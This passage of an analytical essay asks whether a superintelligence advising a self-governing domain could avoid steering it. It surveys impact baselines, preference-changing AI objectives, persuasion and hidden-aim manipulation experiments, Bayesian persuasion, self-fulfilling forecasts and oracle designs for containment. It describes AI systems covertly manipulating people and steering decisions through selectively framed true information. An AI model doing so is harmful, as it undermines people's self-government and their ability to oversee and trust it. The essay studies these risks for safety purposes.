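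Doing nothing isn't always safe, either. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) notes that an AI driving a car on a highway will probably crash if it stops acting. A superintelligence would be in a similar position if the domain's farms depended on its machine parts. Whether stopping the supply counts as a threat also depends on the baseline.

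The remaining baseline is a world in which the AI never existed. A superintelligence that everyone knows about departs from this baseline however little it does, because its presence alone has effects. The comparison also becomes less meaningful with time. Lindner and colleagues note that in a chaotic environment, any act can lead to a world quite unlike the baseline. A penalty for departing from the baseline then either keeps the AI from doing anything or is too weak to prevent real harm, and the problem is worse for an AI that can predict consequences in detail. If the superintelligence had never existed, different couples would have met, and after fifty years most of the domain's younger voters would be different people.

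Natural shifts seem the best of the four baselines for a promise of non-interference. The superintelligence can meet that standard by sending nothing, and it is not to blame for changes the domain makes on its own. But as Vika told a commenter, a baseline describes what happens by default, not what should happen. The promise would still have to specify which departures from the baseline matter, and that the AI need not take back help people wanted.

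### The $250 gift

These baselines all compare outcomes, but an example in *Free to Optimize* suggests outcomes are not enough. Yudkowsky imagines an AI that foresees you will earn $999,750 if it leaves you alone. It wants you to have at least $1 million, so it gives you $250. Compared with the natural course of events, the AI has changed very little, since you earned 99.975 percent of the money yourself.

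But suppose you had decided not to work. The AI would have foreseen that too, and given you the whole million. Compare this with an AI that gives everyone a flat million, whatever they do. If you earn *e* dollars, where *e* is at most a million, you end up with:

- Topping up: (1,000,000 − *e*) + *e* = 1,000,000
- Flat gift: 1,000,000 + *e*

Earning another dollar leaves you a dollar richer if the AI gives you a flat gift, but no richer if it tops you up. The flat gift is 4,000 times as large as the $250 top-up and leaves you with $1,999,750, but it interferes less in the sense that how much you have still depends on what you do.

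One reply is that the AI gave you $250 and left, so if you had then stopped working, you would have had only $250. This is true if we hold the gift fixed, but false if we also imagine that the AI foresaw your laziness. Yudkowsky compares this to Newcomb's problem, in which you can take a closed box alone or also take a smaller sum beside it. A reliable predictor has put a million dollars in the box only if it foresaw that you would take the box alone. People who would take only the closed box reason as though their choice settles what the predictor foresaw, and to be consistent, they should reason about the AI's gift in the same way.

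A more worrying objection is that an AI might give you a flat million because it foresaw your earnings and wanted you to have exactly $1,999,750. Its action and the result would be the same as if it gave everyone a million, yet by this reasoning it would have interfered more. Interference would then depend on how the giver reasoned, which the recipient can't see. Yudkowsky accepts this. He would not care who cured cancer or how, but he does care whether he makes his own way in life. He adds that an AI that wasn't topping you up to a million would be unlikely to give you exactly $250.

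A commenter improved on this by asking what the AI would have done if you had worked more or less. The AI that wanted you to have exactly $1,999,750 would have given you more if you had earned less, so it fails this test without anyone examining its reasoning. The superintelligence could make its promise easier to check by publishing a fixed schedule of gifts. But it might still have chosen the schedule because it foresaw what everyone would do, and no one in the domain could rule that out.

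The flat gift could also reduce what you earn yourself. The example assumes that you go on to earn $999,750 with a million dollars already in the bank, but Yudkowsky's own worry about children with trust funds suggests that many people would earn much less.

### Why an AI might convert Bob

If someone gives you money, you can still judge them by roughly the standards you had before. Choosing a baseline is harder when an AI changes those standards.

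AI researchers usually describe a task as a Markov decision process. At each step the world is in some state, the AI acts, the world moves to a new state, and a fixed reward function scores the move. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) adds a person's cognitive state, written θ. It includes anything that affects how the person judges the AI's actions, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. The AI's actions can change θ, and each θ has its own reward function. The paper calls this model a Dynamic Reward Markov decision process, or DR-MDP.

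In a DR-MDP, a person can judge the same act differently depending on their reward function, θ. If no plan is best under every reward function the person could come to have, the case is "normatively ambiguous", and someone has to choose which reward function to judge by. Carroll and colleagues count the AI as influencing the person if θ develops differently from how it would have if the AI had done nothing at every step. This definition covers side effects as well as the deliberate influence that researchers look for in causal influence diagrams.

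Their main example is Bob, who dislikes conspiracy theories. At each step, an AI can show him some, which makes him a conspiracy theorist, or do nothing, which returns him to his natural state. Bob gives these scores:

| | AI does nothing | AI shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Bob in his natural state | +10 | −100 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | +100 |

Suppose the AI maximizes Bob's satisfaction as he feels it at each moment, roughly as a recommender system does when it learns from clicks. If it does nothing for *H* steps, it earns 10*H*. If it shows him conspiracy theories at every step, his natural self scores the first step at −100, and his converted self scores each of the remaining *H* − 1 steps at +100. The total is

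−100 + 100(*H* − 1) = 100*H* − 200

Over *H* steps, doing nothing earns 10*H*, and converting Bob earns more than that whenever *H* is at least 3. Over two steps, converting him earns 0 and doing nothing earns 20. Over three steps the totals are 100 and 30, and over ten steps they are 800 and 100. The AI will therefore convert Bob if it plans at least three steps ahead, although Bob as he is now would score ten steps of conspiracy theories at −1,000.

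Carroll and colleagues also prove a more general result about an AI that maximizes satisfaction as felt at each moment. If it plans far enough ahead, it will permanently change a person whenever it can and the changed person would give it a higher average reward per step. A superintelligence with this goal, planning for a century beside the domain, might therefore remake a whole population even if that made people only slightly easier to please. Making the AI shortsighted would protect Bob, but not everyone. A shortsighted AI shows readers more clickbait, because the reward is immediate and readers lose trust only later.

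Even if the scores are right, converting Bob is best only if we can add up the satisfaction of his different selves on one scale, and many philosophers and economists dispute that we can. Bob can't solve the problem by scoring his conversion at −10,000, because his converted self could raise his own scores in reply.

### Eight ways to decide whose judgment counts

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that an AI could have when people's preferences change. One of their test cases is Derek, whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate being one. His AI assistant could motivate him to try.

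| Objective | Whose judgment counts | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | Converts Bob |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Converts Bob even in a single step |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | If Bob starts as a conspiracy theorist, keeps him one; makes Derek a poet |
| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have become if the AI did nothing | Makes Derek a poet; gives up on helping people change for the better |
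| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, but the AI must leave the natural course of θ unchanged | Often allows only inaction |
| Myopic reward | The person now, ignoring the future | Serves clickbait; makes Derek a poet |
| Privileged reward | The version of the person that the designers think is right | Someone must pick that version; may still make Derek a poet |
| Pareto-unambiguous desirability (ParetoUD) | Every version the person could become | Often allows only inaction |

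Under ParetoUD, every possible version of the person must find the AI's plan at least as good as inaction. Among the plans that pass, the AI picks one that it could not improve for one version without making it worse for another. Bob's natural self objects to any plan that includes even one conspiracy theory, so the AI can only do nothing. Each of the eight objectives either permits influence that people may not want or is so risk-averse that inaction is often the only optimal act.

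Inaction is less of a drawback for a superintelligence that has promised not to interfere. But ParetoUD would also stop it from answering the question about the dam if the member of parliament could become someone who wished it had kept quiet.

Another example suggests that a better formula would not solve the problem. Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want to now, but she will be glad she did once she is energized. Her scores and the rules by which she changes are the same as Bob's. Many people would want the AI to nudge Diana and leave Bob alone, but a formula that uses only the numbers would give the same answer for both. Someone has to say which changes are welcome and whether a changed preference is still the person's own. The film also raises the second question.

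Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic because people help one another acceptably without a theory of changing selves. This is less reassuring about a superintelligence, which could control far more of someone's future than a human helper can.

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, build on this work. They agree that ParetoUD would probably recommend inaction in many real cases, and they think influence on preferences is natural and unavoidable. They would let an AI pursue a person's well-being only within limits on how it may change that person. One limit restricts conflict between layers of preference, such as short-term wants and lasting values. Another, reflective endorsement, limits how much the person may regret the whole course of events, looking back at the end.

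Reflective endorsement has the same weakness as the final-reward objective. A converted Bob would look back and approve, and he might feel less inner conflict. Kanwal and Tran also want limits on manipulation and on distorting people's beliefs, and most of Bob's protection would have to come from those limits. Someone must also decide how much regret or conflict to allow. Parliament could decide this in the domain, if the superintelligence had not already changed what parliament would tolerate.

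*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) moves the question from one user to a population whose members differ and influence one another, which is closer to the domain's situation. In the referendum, if a superintelligence could convert a few people whom the others trust, it would not have to convert all 6,001 decisive voters itself.

### Histories without a superintelligence

Nesov's remark that physics does not coerce us depends on a baseline as well. In *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, what counts as non-coercion depends on how the world was before a superintelligence began to reshape it. *Human Agency in a Superintelligent World* develops a more elaborate baseline. It starts with every life story a person could have, under every possible set of influences. The whole collection depends only on the person, even though each story depends on what happens in it. Nesov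 then discards the stories in which something rewrites the person's mind, and keeps ones that contain no superintelligence or extraordinarily skilled swindler. Nesov proposes that the person's decisions in the remaining stories, taken together, show what their legitimate decisions are.

This improves on natural shifts because it doesn't depend on a single course of events. Suppose the member of parliament would have opposed the dam only because she happened to sit next to an angry farmer on a train. The natural course of events includes that meeting, but most of her other possible histories do not.

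It is unclear how to combine the histories. If a person supports a dam in 700 of 1,000 histories, her legitimate decision may be to support it, or she may have no settled view. Nesov admits that which histories are legitimate, and how to combine them, is open to interpretation. He thinks the person should mostly settle these questions from within the histories. But this is circular, because we need to know which histories are legitimate before we know which answers to count. For example, if a cult converted her in one history, her converted self would probably vote to include that history.

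Nesov also accepts that a superintelligence can't help people reach these decisions, except in histories where they can ask for help and do. Too much help would make the decisions partly its own. In principle, the superintelligence could still work out the histories, much as a computer runs a program without choosing what the program does. The million people would then have to trust its account of what they would have decided, because they couldn't check it.

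Readers of an earlier post, *Superintelligence Can’t Solve the Problem of Deciding What You’ll Do*, doubted that a decision remains yours just because it happens in your head. One compared the superintelligence to someone boiling a kettle, who does not direct each molecule but still controls whether the water boils. In the same way, an AI that chooses what you see and hear, and knows how you will respond, can get the decision it wants. Nesov replied that if the manipulation is strong enough, you are no longer there to make the decision. Another reader asked what exactly was lost, and whether it would come back if the superintelligence vanished. They also asked why the argument would not rule out human help too, since people who obey a cult leader can still change their minds.

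These are good objections, and Nesov's replies depend on ideas that also need defining. One is a membrane that determines which influences may reach a person, which brings back the problem of defining a boundary. Another is that a person's possible paths of reflection might largely agree. Combining the histories is easy if they do, but the paths may disagree on political questions.

A commenter on *Human Agency in a Superintelligent World* worried, much as Yudkowsky did about trusted helpers, that people who defer to a superintelligence would lose the skills that free will requires. Nesov answered that he was addressing a different claim, that human decisions would naturally become unnecessary. His answer doesn't resolve the worry, because actual people might stop practicing how to run a hospital or judge a politician, while the people in the hypothetical histories would continue.

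A parliament's actual decision could differ from the one it would have made without the superintelligence's influence. Suppose parliament votes to build a dam, and the superintelligence calculates that parliament would otherwise have voted against it. The superintelligence can respect the vote and accept a decision it helped to bring about, or it can stop the dam and overrule an elected parliament on the basis of a hypothetical vote.

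## How much more persuasive than people is AI?

The superintelligence faces that choice only if it can change how parliament votes. Nobody can test a superintelligence, but researchers have measured how persuasive existing AI systems are in short written conversations, and whether expert humans can match them.

### AI against debaters and fundraisers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, June 2026) reports four experiments that compared leading AI models with human persuaders, covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the three experiments on opinions, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, typically chatted about it for 14 minutes, and then rated it again. Nobody told them whether their partner was human. The researchers compared the results with those of a control group who chatted with an AI about a neutral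 subject.

| Human persuaders | Number | Average shift in opinion | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 132 | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Top performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants | 87 | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers, who raise money for charities | 19 | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 56 | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

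The debaters had chosen the issues themselves and done about eight hours of paid research, and they were competing for prizes of up to £1,000. Forty-three of them came back for coaching, in which they practiced against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. After coaching, they shifted opinion by 9.7 points, the best human result, but AI still shifted it 4.1 points more.

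In the fourth experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any of it to Save the Children. The eighteen canvassers who took part came from a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity. Compared with a neutral chat, talking to a canvasser raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and talking to AI raised it by 21.3 pence, a gap of 14.7 pence. The first version of the study put the gap at 10.8 pence, the figure Clark repeats in *Import AI 462*.

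AI's advantage in changing opinions seems to come mainly from how much it writes. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters. The restricted AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Across all the human and AI groups, the number of claims closely predicted how far opinions moved, and it was a stronger predictor than the number of accurate claims. Participants were very bad at telling when their partner's claims were false, so AI may have won partly by giving them more claims than they could check.

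Of the participants who initially opposed a proposal, 48 percent supported it after talking with AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking with humans. At that rate, about 12,500 conversations with supporters of self-government would produce the 6,001 switches needed to decide the domain's referendum. People probably hold firmer views about governing themselves than about an ordinary policy, so it would take more conversations than that, but a superintelligence could talk with all 600,000 voters.

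### Changing minds and getting people to act

A changed opinion matters to the domain only if it leads to a different decision. *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, April 2026) reported two experiments with 14,779 British adults, in which AI models tried to persuade people to sign one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To sign, people had to enter their name and email address on a separate website. Compared with a neutral conversation, a persuasive one raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

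The conversations that changed opinions most were not the ones that won the most signatures. Across the 15 combinations of AI model and conversation type in the first experiment, the correlation between the effect on support for a petition and the effect on signing it was 0.05, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Across the eight persuasion strategies in the second, it was 0.18, which is also indistinguishable from zero with so few strategies. Giving people information about the issue was among the best ways to change their opinions but the worst of the eight at getting them to sign.

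The experiments compared few conditions, and the strategies differed by only 7.5 points in their effect on signing, so the experiments could have missed a modest correlation between opinion change and signing. The separation between the two is more believable, though, because opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already did.

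An opinion poll could therefore miss interference altogether. Suppose 51 percent of the domain's voters favor self-government, and 80 percent of each side intends to vote. Self-government would win by 244,800 votes to 235,200. Now suppose the superintelligence persuades enough opponents to vote that their turnout rises to 84 percent. Self-government loses by 2,160 votes, although nobody has changed their mind and a poll would still find 51 percent in favor. Conversely, an AI could shift many opinions on a question that nobody acts on. Anyone checking the superintelligence's promise would have to track what people do, such as voting and emigrating, as well as what they think.

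### Hidden aims and manipulative tactics

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured how often people choose badly after talking to an AI with a hidden aim. They gave 233 people imaginary decisions about money or personal problems, each with one good option and three harmful ones. Participants discussed each decision with a neutral AI agent, an agent that secretly favored a harmful option, or an agent that had the same hidden aim and a list of psychological tactics.

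In the personal decisions, people moved to a harmful option in 42.3 percent of cases after talking with the agent that had only a hidden aim, and in 12.8 percent after talking with the neutral one. For the financial decisions, the paper's summary gives 62.3 and 35.8 percent, while its results section gives 61.4 and 28.3 percent. In both sets of figures, the hidden aim made harmful shifts much more common. But more than a quarter of the financial choices also got worse with the neutral agent, so the hidden aim caused only some of those shifts. Adding the list of tactics made almost no difference to how often people moved to a harmful option. Most participants found the manipulative agents helpful. Nobody stood to lose real money, however, and people might be more careful when they do.

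A much larger evaluation mostly supports the same conclusion about tactics. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, March 2026) tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in nine studies, covering public policy, finance and health in the United States, Britain and India. About a third of the participants read cards slanted toward one option. Another third talked with a model that had a covert goal and instructions not to deceive. For the rest, the researchers told the model to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to guilt or false urgency. The researchers measured whether participants changed their beliefs and whether they would act on them, for instance by giving up part of a bonus.

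The researchers counted tactics only in the policy conversations. At least one appeared in 30.3 percent of replies from the model told to manipulate, and in 8.8 percent from the model that had only a goal. In those conversations, both versions moved people more than the cards did on three of four measures, but did not differ significantly from each other. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less success, although the model may have turned to them when people were already resisting. The tactics did seem to help in finance, where the model told to manipulate strengthened more people's existing views than the other version did, and in health, where it reversed more people's views. The results also varied by country. AI had its largest effects in finance and its smallest in health, where the model with only a goal was less likely than the cards to strengthen people's existing views.

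These two studies suggest that a promise to avoid a list of forbidden tactics would give people only weak protection. A superintelligence could stop using guilt and false urgency and still often lead people to much the same decisions, because much of the effect seems to come from having a goal for what the other person decides. Steering is therefore a concern even when the AI's methods look acceptable.

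Exposing the tactics might still help people resist. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 488 Americans, who asked for advice from an AI with a harmful hidden aim, such as pushing them toward risky investments. About half of them saw labels that named the AI's tactics and the hidden incentive behind them. On a 100-point scale, beliefs moved 3.3 points toward the AI's aim among people who saw the labels, compared with 15.3 points among those who didn't.

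However, the labels came from the AI itself, which had to choose its tactic before writing each reply. When two of the researchers tried to identify tactics from the text alone, they agreed only moderately, and an AI classifier barely agreed with either. The labels would therefore protect the domain only if the superintelligence reported its own plans honestly. The experiment also didn't test such labels on an honest adviser, so they may have worked partly by making people distrust whatever the AI told them.

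### The case for a ceiling

If persuasion has a natural limit, AI might already be close to it. The best evidence for this comes from a 2025 study by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* tested 19 models on 76,977 people in Britain. Training a model with ten times as much computing power added only about 1.6 points to its effect on opinions. On that trend, gaining another ten points would take about two million times as much computing power. Tailoring the arguments to the person added less than half a point. The researchers estimated that an AI combining the best methods they tried would shift opinions by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.5 points among people who were initially opposed. The newer models in the June 2026 experiments, which argued about other issues, shifted opinions by about 13 or 14 points.

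Adding more factual claims also seems to bring smaller and smaller gains. In the June experiments, each doubling of the number of claims added a similar amount to the effect. AI made about 12 claims per conversation when slowed down and 37 at full speed, and its effect was 4.2 points larger at full speed, or roughly 2.6 points per doubling. On that trend, another five points would take almost 150 claims in one chat, and few people would read them all.

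Skill doesn't seem to make people much more persuasive either. Debaters with years of training moved people only 3.6 points more than ordinary people did. Bocconi University describes a study of single messages in which even small AI models matched human writers, and bigger models seemed to be approaching a limit on persuasiveness.

Most of the effect also fades. In the 2025 experiments, between 36 and 42 percent of it remained after a month. In the June study, AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, and that of the human persuaders fell from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to detect. The effect on donations had also disappeared after about four and a half months. To have a lasting effect, a superintelligence might have to keep talking to people.

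### Why present experiments cannot show one

We can't infer much about a ceiling on AI persuasion from a trend in computing power if other changes matter more. In the same 2025 study, two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o of about the same size differed in persuasiveness by 3.5 points because of their later training, more than Hackenburg and colleagues would expect from a hundredfold increase in computing power. Conversations were 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than written messages, so a limit for single messages need not apply to conversations. A limit for conversations may not apply to a longer relationship either.

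The evidence on personalization is also less settled than that half-point suggests. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) describes a 900-person experiment by Salvi and colleagues in which GPT-4 had personal information about the people it was debating. Its odds of persuading them were 81.2 percent higher than those of a human without such information. That comparison changes both the persuader and the information available, so it can't isolate the value of the information. All these experiments also used fairly thin personal data, such as age and political views, so they don't show what an AI could do with ten years of someone's letters.

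Few experiments have lasted even a week. *Tailored to you* (2026) followed 992 people who asked an AI for advice every day for five days. Several changes in how they dealt with it came mainly from repeated contact, not from personalization. The study did not test persuasion, but it suggests that a single conversation does not reliably show how people respond once they are used to an adviser.

*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* argues that AI would gain influence mainly through such trust, rather than through salesmanship. In its main example, an AI tells a politician that a longtime adviser is secretly undermining them. The AI has usually been right, and ignoring it once cost the state $40 million. The politician's staff and constituents also rely on AI, so the politician hears the same claim from what seem to be several independent sources.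 The essay predicts that AI will get most people to do slightly crazy things that few would now consider acceptable, though not that it will convince anyone that 1 + 1 = 3. The example is invented and assumes that nobody has taken precautions, so it isn't evidence that this would work. But it shows why a 14-minute chat with a stranger leaves out much of what makes advice persuasive. A superintelligence could also earn this trust honestly, through years of good answers.

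*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) compares persuasion to the board game Go, in which AI beat the best human players with strategies they had never imagined. If persuasion is similar, measuring today's methods can't show how persuasive undiscovered ones could be. The comparison is imperfect because a Go program can play itself millions of times and get a clear result each time, while practicing on people is slow and expensive. Some practice is still possible. In the 2025 study, researchers used 56,283 conversations to train a model to predict which reply would be most persuasive. Choosing replies this way made freely available models 2.3 points more persuasive, but added less than a point for the leading commercial ones. A superintelligence that talked with a million people every day would collect that many conversations within hours.

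*AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that the evidence has falsified, or soon will falsify, a prediction that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests. In the June study, AI clearly beat trained humans at persuasion, but supporting a policy or giving part of a £1 bonus to charity is hardly against anyone's interests. Sabour and colleagues tested harmful choices but did not compare AI with human persuaders. *The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI* predicts that AI will become far more persuasive than humans within our lifetimes, but these experiments have not shown this.

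The size of AI's present lead also can't be used to predict how large a superintelligence's lead would be. The participants were volunteers who had agreed to spend several minutes on a subject, which probably makes the effects larger than they would be among busy people. But they were also talking to a stranger about a subject in which they usually had little at stake, and they could not come back with more questions the next day, which may make the effects smaller than an adviser could achieve over years. The experiments don't show which difference matters more.

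A ceiling on persuasiveness would also have to be very low to protect the domain. One voter in a hundred decides the referendum, and a single member of parliament who asks the superintelligence for advice every morning may decide a close vote there.

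## Can a far better-informed mind answer questions without steering the asker?

An adviser that never says anything false can still choose, to a surprising extent, what the person it advises decides. The member of parliament who asks the superintelligence for advice every morning might feel safe if it promised to tell her only the truth, but that promise would rule out only falsehoods, such as forged videos and invented statistics. A ban on all communication would protect her more fully, but she would lose the advice.

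### True facts, arranged for a purpose

Truthfulness limits what a persuader can do. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model argued for or against conspiracy theories using only true statements. Arguing for a theory raised belief in it by about 8 percent, roughly a third of the effect the model had without the restriction. Arguing against one lowered belief by 21 percent. But the model could still use true statements to support a false conclusion, by stressing suggestive facts and leaving out their context.

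An adviser can also mislead without leaving anything out. In *JANUS*, Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou (2026) gave 12 language-model setups 160 invented decisions, each with three true facts in favor and three against. The models summarized the facts once neutrally and once for an institution with a goal, such as raising enrollment, but weren't told how to pursue it. The goal rarely changed which facts they included. But they tended to put the favorable facts earlier and use wording that favored the goal, much as a seller might call a cost of $8,900 "just $8,900". The study didn't measure how readers responded to the summaries, so it doesn't show how many decisions this would change.

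The superintelligence could therefore tell the member of parliament about the old dam failure but mention it last, as something that happened long ago.

### How an honest adviser gets its way

Even if the domain's residents could see through all such shading, an adviser could still steer them by choosing what to find out. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows this with a prosecutor who must report the full result of an investigation but may decide how to investigate. Its numerical example applies equally well to the domain.

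The residents think there is a 30 percent chance that opening the border would be good for them, and they will open it if their estimate reaches 50 percent. The superintelligence wants the border open. It proposes a trial at one port and promises to publish the result, whatever it is. It has designed the trial to succeed every time if opening the border is good, and three times in seven if opening is bad. The residents know all this.

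Imagine 1,000 domains in this position. Opening is good in 300 of them and bad in 700.

| | Opening is good | Opening is bad | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial succeeds | 300 | 300 | 600 |
| Trial fails | 0 | 400 | 400 |

After a success, the residents should believe that opening is good with probability

(0.3 × 1) / (0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 3/7) = 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5

That is just enough for them to open the border, which they do in 60 percent of cases, although they know that opening is good in only 30 percent. The superintelligence has not lied or broken its rule, and the residents have reasoned correctly.

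At most 60 percent of reports can raise a rational person's belief from 0.3 to at least 0.5. Her beliefs after hearing a report must average out, across all the reports she might hear, to what she believed before. So if a fraction *q* of reports raise her belief to at least 0.5, then 0.5*q* can be no more than 0.3.

The residents gain nothing from this advice if wrongly opening the border is as bad as wrongly keeping it shut. With the advice, they open it wrongly in 300 cases out of 1,000. If they had never asked, they would have kept it shut, which would have been wrong in the 300 cases where opening is good. A trial that revealed the truth would have let them decide correctly every time.

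One defense is to be harder to convince. If the domain's law required at least 75 percent confidence before opening the border, a trial that succeeded in all 300 good cases could succeed in at most 100 of the 700 bad ones and still be persuasive, because 300/400 = 0.75. The superintelligence would then have a reason to design a more informative trial, and wrong decisions would fall from 300 to 100. But this works only against an adviser that wants the border opened, since one that preferred it shut could stay silent.

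A better defense is to ask for everything the superintelligence knows. That is practical for a single trial, but a superintelligence might know ten million facts about the border, and somebody has to pick the few dozen that a parliament has time to read. The model also assumes an adviser who can't hide a result once it is in. An adviser that could decide afterward what to publish would have even more room to steer the residents, at least until they learned to be suspicious when it reported nothing.

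### Forecasts that make themselves true

Forecasts can influence the events that later show whether they were right, so they may constrain an adviser less than they seem to. Suppose the superintelligence publishes its estimate of the risk that the domain's largest bank will fail this year. If it announces a risk of at least 50%, depositors rush to withdraw their money and the bank has a 90% chance of failing. If it announces a lower risk, depositors stay calm and the chance is 10%.

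If the adviser forecast a 30 percent risk that the bank would fail, the true risk would become 10 percent, and if it forecast 60 percent, the true risk would become 90 percent. Only forecasts of 10 percent and 90 percent would be accurate. An adviser committed to accuracy must choose one of them, and its choice largely decides whether the bank survives.

Economists have argued for almost a century about whether a public forecast can be accurate when people react to it. In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) recounts that Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible, because people's reactions to a public forecast can make it wrong. In 1954 Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, proved that an accurate forecast exists if people respond to it smoothly enough. *Performative Prediction*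 (2023) notes that Simon was thinking of elections, where voters may shift toward the expected winner or toward the underdog. A forecast that self-government will easily win the referendum could lead some of its supporters to stay home.

Perdomo shows that a computer can find such forecasts efficiently, even when people's reactions change suddenly. But a good forecast needs more than this kind of accuracy. Predictions can match outcomes on average yet explain none of the differences between cases, even when other predictions would have made the outcomes more predictable.

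Paying the forecaster for honesty does not help either. A proper scoring rule pays forecasters most, on average, for reporting what they believe, as long as the report does not affect the event. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a bank for which a forecast of a 10, 60 or 90 percent chance of failure would make itself accurate. Under the quadratic score, a common proper scoring rule, an accurate forecast of 10 or 90 percent earns 0.82 on average, while an accurate forecast of 60 percent earns 0.52. The forecaster therefore has a reason to avoid the uncertain outcome but no reason to prefer a safe bank to a doomed one. Often the best-paid forecast is also inaccurate, and errors of more than 5 to 10 percent were common in the researchers' simulations.

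### Taking the choice away

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposes two designs for an AI that only answers questions. One of them, the counterfactual oracle, answers as if nobody will read its answer. Occasionally, a random event hides the answer from everyone, and an automatic system waits for the outcome, then rewards the oracle for accuracy. The oracle gets no reward when people do read its answer, so it has no incentive to influence how they react.

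An oracle that predicts what would happen if nobody read its answer can be wrong once people read it. In a small experiment, such an oracle learned to predict the profits of 26 invented companies. Publishing a prediction changed a company's profit to 70 percent of what it would have been plus 60 percent of the prediction. A company that would have made 6 therefore made 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8 after the oracle predicted 6. Only a prediction of 10.5 would have come true. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects that someone who has just read an answer gains little from knowing what would have happened if she hadn't.

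This objection is strong for predictions of company profits but weak for warnings. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that when we ask about future risks, we want predictions that people will then keep from coming true. For example, if the superintelligence warns that a river will flood the lower town unless someone acts, nobody minds when the town builds a wall and stays dry.

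A more practical limit is that someone must be able to check the hidden answers. Armstrong and O'Rourke say that asking whether a medical treatment will work is useful only if people test the treatment when the answer stays hidden. Similarly, parliament would occasionally have to build a dam without advice. The domain would also have to trust the superintelligence to follow the rule, because it has no control over how the superintelligence learns.

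Another approach is to forecast the outcome of each action people might take. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) gives an example from an epidemic. Suppose a government will order social distancing if the forecast chance of many infections is above one half, and distancing is sure to prevent them. Then no single forecast can be right, but the forecast "many infections without distancing, few with it" is right whatever the government does.

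Conditional forecasts suit the dam, since parliament will either approve it or not, but they suit the bank less well. A depositor who hears that the bank will probably fail if people panic, and probably survive if they don't, still has to guess what everyone else will do. Only one branch of a conditional forecast happens, so nobody can check the rest. And the superintelligence would still decide whether to forecast the floods, the cost or the number of farmers who lose their land.

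Heitzig would let an oracle's forecasts influence people, since they consult it for that purpose, but would not let it choose among several answers that would each come true if announced. Instead of one number, the oracle would report a set of numbers, selected by a mathematical rule that people laid down in advance. In Heitzig's example, a founder asks how likely her startup is to succeed, and announcing 10, 80 or 90 percent would make that number correct. One version of the rule starts from the 40 percent chance she would have without any answer, and gives values between 10 and 40 percent. Another includes every self-fulfilling number and gives a range from 10 to 90 percent.

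Someone still has to choose between these versions. Announcing the wide range also affects the outcome, because on Heitzig's assumptions it leaves her chance of success at about 41 percent. But someone other than the oracle chooses the version, before anyone has asked about a particular startup.

### Twenty short answers

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, can choose only from a short list of answers that people think are safe, such as yes and no. They meant it to stop an AI from talking its way out of confinement, which it is unlikely to do with one word. But one word can decide a vote, so the design, like a cap on bits, is much less useful against steering.

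A superintelligence can also steer the asker through a series of short answers, even if it must be truthful. Many yes-or-no questions have only one honest answer, but if five out of twenty are close enough for either answer to be defensible, the superintelligence can choose among 32 overall pictures of the domain's situation. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn that individually safe answers can be dangerous together. They would therefore reward the oracle separately for each answer, so that it has no reason to plan a series.

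They also sensibly advise asking questions whose best answer stays the same whether or not people hear it. The worst questions are those where naming a possibility is enough to make it likely. By this test, it is fine to ask which bridges are weakest but not which party leader will win the next election.

### An adviser with nothing to gain

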